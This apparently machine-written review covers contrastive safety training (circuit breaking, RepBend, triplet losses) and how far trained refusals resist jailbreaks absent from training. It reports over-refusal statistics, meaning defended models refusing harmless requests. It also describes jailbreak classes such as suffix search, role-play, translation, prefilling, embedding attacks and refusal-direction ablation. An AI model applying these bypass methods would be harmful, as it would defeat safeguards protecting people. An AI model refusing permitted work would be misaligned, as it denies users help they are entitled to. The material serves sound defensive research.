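# Contrastive safety training and its resistance to unseen jailbreaks

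## Refusal training, jailbreaks and what counts as an unseen attack

Contrastive safety training is a family of methods that teach a large language model to refuse harmful requests. The training data pair or group safe examples with unsafe ones, and the training rewards the model for keeping the two kinds apart. Some methods compare whole answers, making a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer to the same request. Others act on the network's internal representations. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes a method that pushes apart the representations of harmful requests and of harmless requests that resemble them.

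A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model give an answer it was trained to refuse. People keep inventing new kinds, and a developer can train only on the kinds it already has. The open question is whether refusals hold against a kind of attack absent from the training data. One view is that training that reshapes the network's internals carries over to new attacks. Another is that ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A third is that refusals don't extend far beyond the kinds of attack in the training examples.

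In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in its input. Its failure rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% on theirs. Circuit breaking, another of the 12, moves the representations of harmful answers away from their original positions so that the model cannot continue those answers coherently. It failed on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

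Commercial systems have a better but mixed record. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it tried, but that the time needed had risen from about 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI published tests of four leading models. Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are for whole products. Davies credits the gains to targeted investment, including both extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, so the figures don't show how much the training contributed.

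### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The model generates refusals the same way it generates any other text.

Before safety training, a model will often answer harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained chat version gave none.

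Developers usually combine several methods to train a model to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

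Only some refusal training is contrastive. Supervised fine-tuning uses only good answers, whereas DPO requires a bad answer to compare with each good one. RLHF falls between the two, because comparisons between answers are used to train a reward model and affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

### Where the refusal boundary lies

A well-trained model answers a question about what methamphetamine does to the heart and refuses one about how to make it. The line between what a model answers and what it refuses is its refusal boundary. Researchers use the term for boundaries in three different places, and a method can improve one without changing the others.

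The most familiar kind of refusal training sorts prompts into those the model should answer, like the heart question, and those it should refuse, like the synthesis request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this as the traditional approach for the models behind ChatGPT. The paper illustrates the approach's weakness with two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnics, which ask for exactly the same information. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded version and refused the blunter one.

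Alternatively, training can distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. An answer to the heart question would be unsafe if it included a synthesis route, even though the question is innocent, while a reply to the synthesis request that explained why the law controls the drug would be safe. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 on this principle, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score so that a clearly unsafe answer scores zero. DPO also compares whole responses, though its pairs may all come from a narrow range of prompts.

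The last boundary lies inside the network, where each layer turns the text into a representation, a long vector of numbers. The two methamphetamine prompts become two points in the same space. If harmful and harmless requests gather in different regions, the boundary is whatever separates those regions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones and calls the result the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction largely stopped refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

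Later work complicates this account but doesn't overturn it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline or wrongly refuse, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B the sets had clearly different directions, but pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, built on evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model can therefore represent the synthesis request as harmful and still answer it.

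### The main classes of attack

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a change to a prompt's form that keeps the harmful intent but makes the model less likely to refuse. Classes of attack differ in which part of the form they change.

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that an attacker finds with a search algorithm and adds to the end of a request. The best-known algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internals to look for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by agreeing. According to the survey of attacks in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), these strings also work on other models, including closed ones. In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to speak as an unrestricted character or sets the request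 inside a fiction. Ordinary users write these prompts by hand. A rewording attack keeps the request but changes its tone, justification or apparent purpose.

Translating a request into another language exploits the unevenness of safety training across languages. *TERM* (2026) tests defences against seven families of attack, including translation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) defines a many-shot prompt as one that packs many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour into a single message. A multi-turn attack spreads the harmful intent over a conversation, and the attacker can adjust each message to the model's last reply. Prefilling leaves the request unchanged and fixes the first tokens of the answer, typically to something compliant, before the model generates the rest. It requires some control over generation, which anyone running an open model has.

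Chua and colleagues found these differences inside the network when they measured three types of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Role-play personas weakened the model's refusal signal but left its harm signal on. Automated rewording suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal in place. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. There is no obvious reason why a defence that repairs one of these failures would repair the other two, so the class of attack is worth tracking.

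### Three grades of novelty

Almost every paper on a new defence tests it on something the model did not see in training, but the papers differ widely in what was new about the test.

The mildest grade of unseen attack applies a familiar form to a new topic. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* uses a training set of 100 HarmBench requests paired with jailbroken rewrites, and a test set of 100 different requests in the same format. Success on this test rules out simple memorisation of the requests, but the test is still in-distribution because the model was trained on the same kind of attack.

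At the next grade, the attack takes a form that was absent from training, which is what "unseen attack" ought to mean. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests this with a defence that selects and rescales parts of a model's attention mechanism. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak templates or suffixes, rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. The standard version, trained on three families of attack, rejected 96.58%. It is encouraging that the extra families added almost nothing for this defence. However, the defence is added to a model that has already had safety training, which may have included similar attacks, so they are unseen in the defence's own training data but perhaps not in the model's earlier training. The comparison also does not require the attacker to adapt to the defence.

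An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and searches for prompts that beat the defended model itself. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from the two tests they see most often, replaying a fixed collection of old jailbreaks and running a stock algorithm such as GCG with a modest computing budget. Their attacks ran in a loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results, keeping the best and trying again. They automated this loop with reinforcement learning, search and gradients, and also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

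*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using this standard even though few real attackers have the design documents. A determined attacker may put in far more effort than a developer's own testers, so the testers get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to compensate.

An adaptive attack can use an old idea. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough once tuned to each defence. A defence can work against several new forms of attack and still fail against a persistent search within an old one. Such a failure shows that the defence has gaps, not that the training taught the model nothing general. The invented figures below describe a defence trained only on role-play attacks, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

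| Test | What is new | Harmful answers, undefended model | Harmful answers, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompts on new topics | The topic | 60 | 2 |
| Suffixes found earlier on another model | The form of attack | 50 | 20 |
| Search run against the defended model | The attacker adapts | 95 | 90 |

The same model could show a thirtyfold reduction in the first row, real but partial carry-over in the second, and almost no protection in the third. A paper that included only the first row could therefore accurately report a thirtyfold reduction.

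### What an attack success rate measures

The figures in that table are attack success rates, the field's standard measure. The name misleads a little. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate usually counts the share of harmful requests on which the attacker got an answer, and not the share of attempts that worked. The number of tries behind each request then matters enormously. If one try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

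$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1% and 392 tries, this comes to 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, which sampled 392 answers per request for one method and a single answer for its rival. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two rates do not measure the same thing.

They also put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness and counted a request as a success if any answer passed. The success rate was 83%. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) similarly warns that sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards of current systems about half the time with 10 attempts.

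Somebody or something must also decide whether an answer was harmful. This judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share $t$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose a strong defence has a true rate of 2%, and the judge has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. The measured rate is 6.7%, and most of the recorded successes are false positives. The judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Contrastive training can cause this problem because it can change what a failed attack looks like. Circuit breaking aims to make harmful answers incoherent, and a judge that scores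 polite refusals accurately may misclassify incoherent text. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because they were concerned about scoring errors.

The choice of requests matters as much as the judge. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues took from an earlier study included tips for using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. They found that only one of ten requests in that study's political category clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model can also be much harder to jailbreak on some harmful topics than on others. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

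The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists what researchers must report to make a safety test's result interpretable: the behaviours that count as harmful, the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the judge, the exact model and settings, and any loss of usefulness on harmless requests. The last item is easy to leave out, but it matters because a model that refuses every request, including harmless ones, has an attack success rate of zero.

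## The case that a boundary inside the network carries over to unseen attacks

Attackers can word a request in endless ways, but they want far fewer distinct answers. Every jailbreak aimed at a methamphetamine recipe, for example, must get the model to write one. If the network represents that answer in much the same way whichever prompt led to it, developers can train on the representation without having to foresee the prompts. The protection should then hold against role-play, gibberish suffixes and attacks nobody has invented yet.

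Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) made this argument for circuit breaking, which they call "attack-agnostic", in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. In their account, ordinary refusal training gives the model a refusing state to enter but leaves the harmful states intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, protects against those attacks but often few others. A defence that acts on harmful outputs needs to cover only a definable set of outputs. It also has more than one chance to work, because the attacker has to keep the model producing the harmful answer to the end, while the defence can interrupt at any token.

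The argument depends on harmful answers sharing a representation. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) finds a similar assumption, stated or implied, in a lot of earlier work and calls it the universality hypothesis. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) offers some support. It measured how closely a prompt's representation aligned with a direction for harmfulness, and found that several types of jailbreak reduced the alignment by the end of the prompt. But one persona jailbreak reduced it less in Qwen 14B and still succeeded 96.88% of the time. Chua and colleagues likewise found that role-play, rewording and code disturb different internal signals. These studies all measured prompts, though, and the argument is about answers, so it can still hold if quite different prompts lead to answers with similar representations.

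A side experiment by Zou and colleagues tests the premise more directly. They trained a small classifier, known as a probe, on plain harmful and harmless exchanges to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using only the network's representations. They then stopped the model whenever the probe detected harm. The share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, averaged over plain requests and four attacks. Harmful answers produced in quite different ways therefore share something that a simple classifier can detect. However, the attackers did not know about the probe, so they had no reason to hide this shared feature.

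### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking starts from a safety-trained model and uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains short harmful requests with harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so showing it one tends to put the network into its refusing state. The training needs the network to be in the state that produces a harmful answer. The researchers therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer, so that the network processed the text as if it had already failed to refuse. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

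Training then compares two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes. Both read the same text. Write $h$ for the frozen copy's representation and $h'$ for the changing copy's, with a subscript $h$ for harmful text and $b$ for benign text. The cosine term applies to harmful text:

$$L_{\text{break}}=\max\left(0,\ \cos(h_h,h'_h)\right).$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training lowers the similarity between the new representation of a harmful answer and the old one, from which the original model could have continued writing. The term reaches zero once the two are perpendicular, and turning the new representation further does not lower it.

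The retain term applies to benign text and penalises any movement at all:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\lVert h_b-h'_b\rVert_2.$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{break}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. All the weight is on breaking at the start, and the two terms have equal weight by the end. The whole procedure took 150 steps, acted on layers 10 and 20 of the network, and needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

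The two terms of the loss create a contrast by moving one group of examples and holding the other still, although neither term compares a harmful example with a harmless one. This forces the network to learn some feature that tells the groups apart, but the loss doesn't determine which feature.

Zou and colleagues also looked at when the break happens. They prefilled the opening of a drug-synthesis answer, and the representations in both of their models diverged from those of the original models while the network was still processing the prefilled words. When they slightly disguised the drug's name, the break in Mistral 7B came only after the model had begun to write. They describe this as common under attack, with the model starting to comply and then producing nonsense before it gives any harmful information.

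### Circuit breaking against attacks absent from its training

Zou and colleagues tested two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on requests from HarmBench. They had first removed training examples that closely resembled the benchmark's. They compared these models with R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG suffixes by HarmBench's creators, some of whom also worked on circuit breaking. The table gives attack success rates in percent. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request.

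| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, trained against GCG | Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
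| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The GCG and PAIR rows are the best evidence for the attack-agnostic view. Training against GCG worked very well on GCG but barely helped against PAIR. Circuit breaking, which trained on neither attack, did slightly worse against GCG and far better against PAIR. Circuit breaking also carried over to images. In a version of Mistral that accepts pictures, adversarially altered images produced harmful answers 91.0% of the time before circuit breaking and 14.3% after, although the researchers had added image examples to the training set.

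However, PAIR still succeeded on nearly a quarter of requests to Mistral. The researchers also chose their training settings by checking performance on a fixed set of HarmBench attacks, so those attacks had some influence on the design even though they were absent from the training examples. The tests used single messages and attackers with a fixed method. People who spread a request over a conversation later succeeded much more often, and the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request.

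For the translation test, Zou and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the requests into Simplified Chinese, Italian, Ukrainian, Thai, Zulu and Guarani, and the answers back into English for the judge. Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking gave harmful answers at a rate between 2.9% and 5.0% in every language. Mistral's rate with circuit breaking varied more and was 12.8% in Thai. These low rates are weaker evidence for an internal boundary than they appear, because a version of Mistral specially trained only to resist GCG suffixes averaged 4.7%, compared with 7.3% for the circuit-breaking version. Llama also had little room to improve in Zulu, where the original model's rate was only 4.6%.

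The researchers found a clearer limit when they varied the topic instead of the attack. They split the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Each model did well in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. For Llama 3 8B, protection depended largely on how close the tested harm was to the training harms. Mistral was less sensitive to this. These results are consistent with the original argument, which covered only the outputs in the set. But they mean that the developer has to list harms instead of attacks, a job that is probably easier but not yet finished.

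Circuit breaking reduced ability only slightly. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, Llama 3 8B went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests went from 68.8 to 68.3. The version of Mistral trained against GCG fell much further on MT-Bench, from 7.60 to 6.00. However, circuit breaking raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

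Circuit breaking looks worse on harder harmless requests. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The original Llama 3 8B answered 92.0% of them, and the publicly released circuit-breaking version answered 52.4%. A circuit-breaking model they trained themselves on different data answered 89.2%, so the method does not have to cause a large drop.

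### RepBend and the comparison with output training

Yousefpour and colleagues proposed a variant called RepBend. Its loss has four terms:

$$\tfrac12\lVert h'_b-h_b\rVert_2-\alpha\lVert h'_h-h_h\rVert_2-\beta\,S+\gamma\,K.$$

The first term holds safe representations in place, as in circuit breaking. The second rewards straight-line distance from the old harmful representations, whereas circuit breaking rewards a change of angle. $S$ is the average cosine similarity among the new representations of unsafe prompts and their answers, and rewarding it draws them towards a single refusal-like direction. $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Training computes it only on safe text.

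Across eight benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell from 60.64% to 3.25% for Mistral 7B and from 34.00% to 3.13% for Llama 3 8B. Yousefpour and colleagues label seven of the eight benchmarks out-of-distribution. The label is generous, because it covers new prompts as well as new methods of attack, and some of the seven are collections of jailbreak prompts of a kind the training data also contained. The suffix, prefilling and embedding tests are the better evidence. (In an embedding attack, the attacker skips words altogether and searches directly for the vectors to feed into the network's first layer.)

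The study also makes a fairly direct comparison between training a model's internal representations and training its outputs. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes harmful answers less probable without using the representations. Yousefpour and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B with the same pool of training data.

| Test on Llama 3 8B | NPO | RepBend |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks that need no access to the model's internals | 1.08 | 3.00 |
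| GCG suffixes | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| Prefilling | 20.42 | 4.17 |
| Embedding attack | 51.67 | 3.33 |
| Harmless requests in jailbreak style, share answered | 43.2 | 89.2 |

Output training protected slightly better against the attacks available to an ordinary user, but the resulting model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. Internal training protected better when the attacker could control the opening of the answer or had access to the network itself. The results therefore support the claim that changing representations gives protection that changing outputs does not, though mostly against attacks that require an open model.

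They also removed the refusal direction from the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Attacks then succeeded 80.31% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B, 33.75% on the released circuit-breaking model and 5.94% on RepBend. The new protection evidently does not depend on the old refusal direction. But an attack that searches the embedding space using a learned safety direction still succeeded against it on 39.06% of HarmBench requests, down from 58.44%.

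RepBend is sensitive to its settings, and further training on harmful data undoes it. Based on a later study's tests of the released model, it may also have greater drawbacks than its own paper reported.

### The triplet loss

That later study is Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They point out that the circuit-breaking loss has the form of one of the earliest contrastive losses, published in 2006, and that researchers in other fields have since moved on to better ones. Their replacement begins with four properties that the trained network should have:

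1. New benign representations stay close to the old benign ones.
2. New harmful representations are far from the old harmful ones.
3. New benign and new harmful representations are far from each other.
4. New harmful representations are close to one another, so that the model gives uniform refusals instead of detailed answers.

Circuit breaking aims at the first two properties, and RepBend adds the fourth. Only the new loss includes the third, which most resembles drawing a boundary.

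A triplet loss compares distances among three points: an anchor, a point that should be near it and a point that should be far from it. It asks for the far point to be further away than the near one by at least a fixed amount, the margin. Let $c'$ be the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch of training examples, and let $d$ be a distance that mixes straight-line distance with angle. The loss for a harmful example is

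$$L_h=\max\left(0,\ d(h'_h,c')-d(h'_h,h_h)+m_h\right),$$

and for a benign example it is

$$L_b=\max\left(0,\ d(h_b,h'_b)-d(h'_b,c')+m_b\right),$$

where $m_h$ and $m_b$ are the margins. Training minimises a weighted sum of the average $L_b$, the average $L_h$ and the same divergence penalty that RepBend uses.

Suppose both margins are 5, and a harmful answer sits 4 units from the harmful centre $c'$ and 6 units from its old position. Its loss is $4-6+5=3$, so training keeps moving it towards the centre and away from its old position. Once it is 2 units from the centre and 9 from its old position, the sum is $2-9+5=-2$. The loss cannot go below zero, so it becomes zero and the example stops influencing training. A harmless answer that has moved 1 unit from its old position and lies 4 units from the harmful centre has a loss of $1-4+5=2$. If its distance from the centre grows to 8, its loss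 is also zero.

Now suppose that an unseen attack leads to a harmful answer 12 units from the harmful centre and only 1 unit from its old position. The network has hardly changed there, and the original model's harmful answer may still be available. The formula would give this point a loss of $12-1+5=16$, but training never computes it because the loss is averaged only over the training examples. Training can therefore finish with a loss of zero while the gap remains. Training may still move such points, since all inputs share the same weights and an update made for one example also shifts others. Protection could carry over to new attacks in this way, but the loss does not measure whether it has, so finding out requires a test on unseen attacks.

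### Circuit breaking and RepBend as special cases

Simko and colleagues show that both older methods follow from the triplet loss when some of the distances are set to zero. For circuit breaking, drop the distance to the harmful centre from both formulas. Measure the remaining harmful distance by angle, as $1-\cos(h_h,h'_h)$, and set $m_h=1$. The harmful loss becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ 0-(1-\cos(h_h,h'_h))+1\right)=\max\left(0,\ \cos(h_h,h'_h)\right),$$

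which is the cosine term from before. With $m_b=0$, the benign loss reduces to the distance a benign representation has moved, which is the retain term.

RepBend keeps the harmful centre in the harmful formula, because rewarding every pair of vectors for pointing the same way amounts to rewarding each one for pointing towards their average. It drops the centre from the benign formula. Its margin is in effect infinite, so the maximum never reaches zero and the loss can go on falling as harmful representations move ever further away. That explains why RepBend needs a carefully chosen stopping point. A finite margin removes the problem. (The proof sets the divergence penalty aside.)

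The framework also let Simko and colleagues remove one part of the loss at a time. Without the third property, the explicit separation of benign from harmful representations, the loss performed about as well as the full version. It was slightly worse against GCG suffixes (1.43% versus 0%) and better against embedding attacks (7.32% versus 12.20%). The separation term looks most like a boundary, but it has the least evidence that it helps. Most of the improvement over the older methods seems to come from the margin and from gathering the harmful representations together.

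### Hard negatives

In contrastive learning, a hard negative is an example that is easy to confuse with the opposite class, which here means a harmful representation that resembles a benign one. A model that already refuses plain harmful requests produces few hard negatives from them, so Simko and colleagues create more. They insert a small attack module at a randomly chosen layer and train it to alter the representations there so that the model produces harmful answers. These altered representations make up 30% of the harmful training examples. A new module at a new layer replaces the old one every 30 steps, and each module keeps learning as the defence improves.

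This partly addresses the problem of the distant point. The training searches for places where the defence is weak and includes them in the loss, without anyone having to think of a prompt that leads there. But the search covers only what a simple module can reach from the training examples, and a future jailbreak may not land in the same places.

### Results on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B

Simko and colleagues tested suffix attacks on 80 HarmBench requests, with one attempt at each. They used GCG, which optimizes a suffix to make the model begin its answer with a fixed agreeable opening, and REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger variant that rewards a suffix for producing answers that a judge rates as harmful. They tested embedding attacks on 41 requests, trying six attack settings on each and counting the most harmful result. Two judges scored the answers. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict,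 and StrongREJECT gives a score that the researchers turned into a verdict with a threshold of one half.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG, HarmBench judge | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.25 | 52.50 | 100.00 | 90.24 |
| Circuit breaking | 2.86 | 13.75 | 90.24 | 29.27 |
| RepBend | 2.86 | 11.25 | 73.17 | 39.02 |
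| Triplet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.85 | 12.20 |
| Triplet with hard negatives | 0.00 | 3.75 | 75.61 | 4.88 |

The suffix results are strong, and nothing suggests that the training data contained optimised suffixes. But with only 80 requests, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The version with hard negatives failed on three requests (3.75%), so the two triplet models are not distinguishable on this test. There is stronger evidence for the lead over circuit breaking, which failed on 11 of the 80.

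The embedding results depend on the judge. For the same triplet model, the HarmBench classifier counted 66% of requests as successes and StrongREJECT counted 12%. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the HarmBench classifier, which tends to react to the first words of an answer even when the rest is nonsense. Since these defences often produce a compliant opening followed by gibberish, StrongREJECT is probably closer to what an attacker would find useful. RepBend beats circuit breaking under one judge and loses to it under the other, and whether hard negatives appear to help or hurt also depends on the judge.

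Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can try several settings. As scored by StrongREJECT, a single attack setting succeeded against circuit breaking 6.91% of the time on average, and taking the best of six raised the rate to 29.27%. For the triplet model, the rate rose from 2.44% to 12.20%. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for their embedding attack on the circuit-breaking Llama, using the HarmBench judge. Simko and colleagues changed the search algorithm and its starting text, allowed six settings, and reached 90% on the released model with the same judge.

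The triplet model kept its ordinary ability, scoring 74.30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 75.36% for the original. The released RepBend model scored 49.05%, and some of its answers turned into gibberish partway through the arithmetic. None of these benchmarks consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which X-Boundary, another representation-based method, was designed to handle.

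Results on Mistral 7B were weaker. Simko and colleagues kept the settings they had used for Llama and ran the embedding attacks again. The success rate measured with StrongREJECT was 34.15% for the triplet model and 41.46% for circuit breaking, but the order reversed with the HarmBench judge, at 97.56% and 85.37%. Better settings might close some of the gap. The large advantage on Llama has not yet carried over to another model of similar size, let alone a large one.

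### Random capitals and translations

Simko and colleagues also measured how well the change inside the network carries over to new formats. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, and made altered copies by capitalising letters at random and by translating the text into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. For an altered copy $a$ of a harmful text they computed

$$\frac{d(h'_a,h_a)}{d(h'_h,h_h)},$$

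the distance that training had moved the altered text divided by the distance it had moved the original. A ratio near 1 means that the defence treats both alike, and a ratio near 0 means that it has hardly touched the altered text. They took the lowest ratio for each request and averaged over requests and layers. By straight-line distance, circuit breaking scored 0.63, RepBend 0.70 and the triplet loss 0.80. Random capitals gave circuit breaking more trouble than any of the five languages did, with a ratio of 0.76 against 0.80 for Ukrainian, its lowest among the translations.

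The ratios suggest that the effect of training extends well beyond the original wording. They do not give an attack success rate, because the test generates no answers and uses no judge. It is unknown how far a representation must move before the model can no longer give the harmful answer, and the ratio does not show the distances moved. If one defence moves the original text by 1,000 units and a translation by 630, while another moves them by 500 and 400, the second has the better ratio (0.80 against 0.63) even though it moves the translation less. A middling ratio can also accompany a low success rate. In tests by Zou and colleagues, circuit breaking held harmful answers from Llama 3 8B to 3.3% in both Chinese and Ukrainian.

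### Which attacks were really unseen

The 10,000 harmful examples used to train the triplet model came from two public collections, both of which contain jailbreaks. The first comes from *WildGuard* (2024), in which Rao, Han and colleagues extracted tactics from real conversations with chatbots and combined two to seven of them to disguise each harmful request. The second comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which found 5,700 distinct clusters of tactics in such conversations, including role-play, and used them to build a set of 262,000 prompts with responses. RepBend's training drew on the same two collections.

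Role-play and rewording were therefore in-distribution for both methods, so low attack success rates on such prompts are weak evidence of resistance to new classes of attack. Optimised suffixes and embedding attacks are a fairer test. For role-play, the 2024 circuit-breaking study is a better test because its harmful examples were short, direct requests and answers. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks, many of them personas, fell from 77.4% to 6.8% on Mistral 7B. The drop on Llama 3 8B, from 8.3% to zero, is less informative because Meta's safety training had already stopped most of these jailbreaks.

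## The case that safety training reaches only the first few output tokens

Circuit breaking is meant to stop a harmful answer at any token. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that ordinary safety training, by contrast, mostly changes how a model starts its answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. If they are right, several kinds of jailbreak work for the same reason. They get the model past its usual opening refusal, and the training does little to prevent what comes next.

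### The first token and the rest

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given everything before it. Write $x$ for a harmful request, $h$ for a harmful answer, $h_1$ for the first token of that answer and $h_{>1}$ for the rest. Then

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. Safety training can make the product small by shrinking either factor, and a plain request does not reveal which one it shrank.

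Suppose, for simplicity, that a request has only one possible harmful answer. A model gives the first token of that answer a probability of 0.001 and, after that token, completes the answer with probability 0.95. It therefore gives the harmful answer with probability 0.00095, or less than once in a thousand tries. If an attacker supplies the first token, the rate rises to 95%.

A second model gives the same first token a probability of 0.1 but then completes the harmful answer with probability 0.0095. The product is again 0.00095, so the two models would get the same score on a test with plain requests. Forcing the second model to start with that token produces a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. Qi and colleagues call this deep alignment, meaning that the model can recover from a harmful start.

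### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

Safety-trained models refuse in very uniform language. On the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

To test how much such phrases affect whether a model gives harmful answers, Qi and colleagues prefilled them in base models, which had received no safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

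| Fixed opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model is trained on ordinary text, in which a sentence that starts with an apology and a refusal rarely goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening very likely and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

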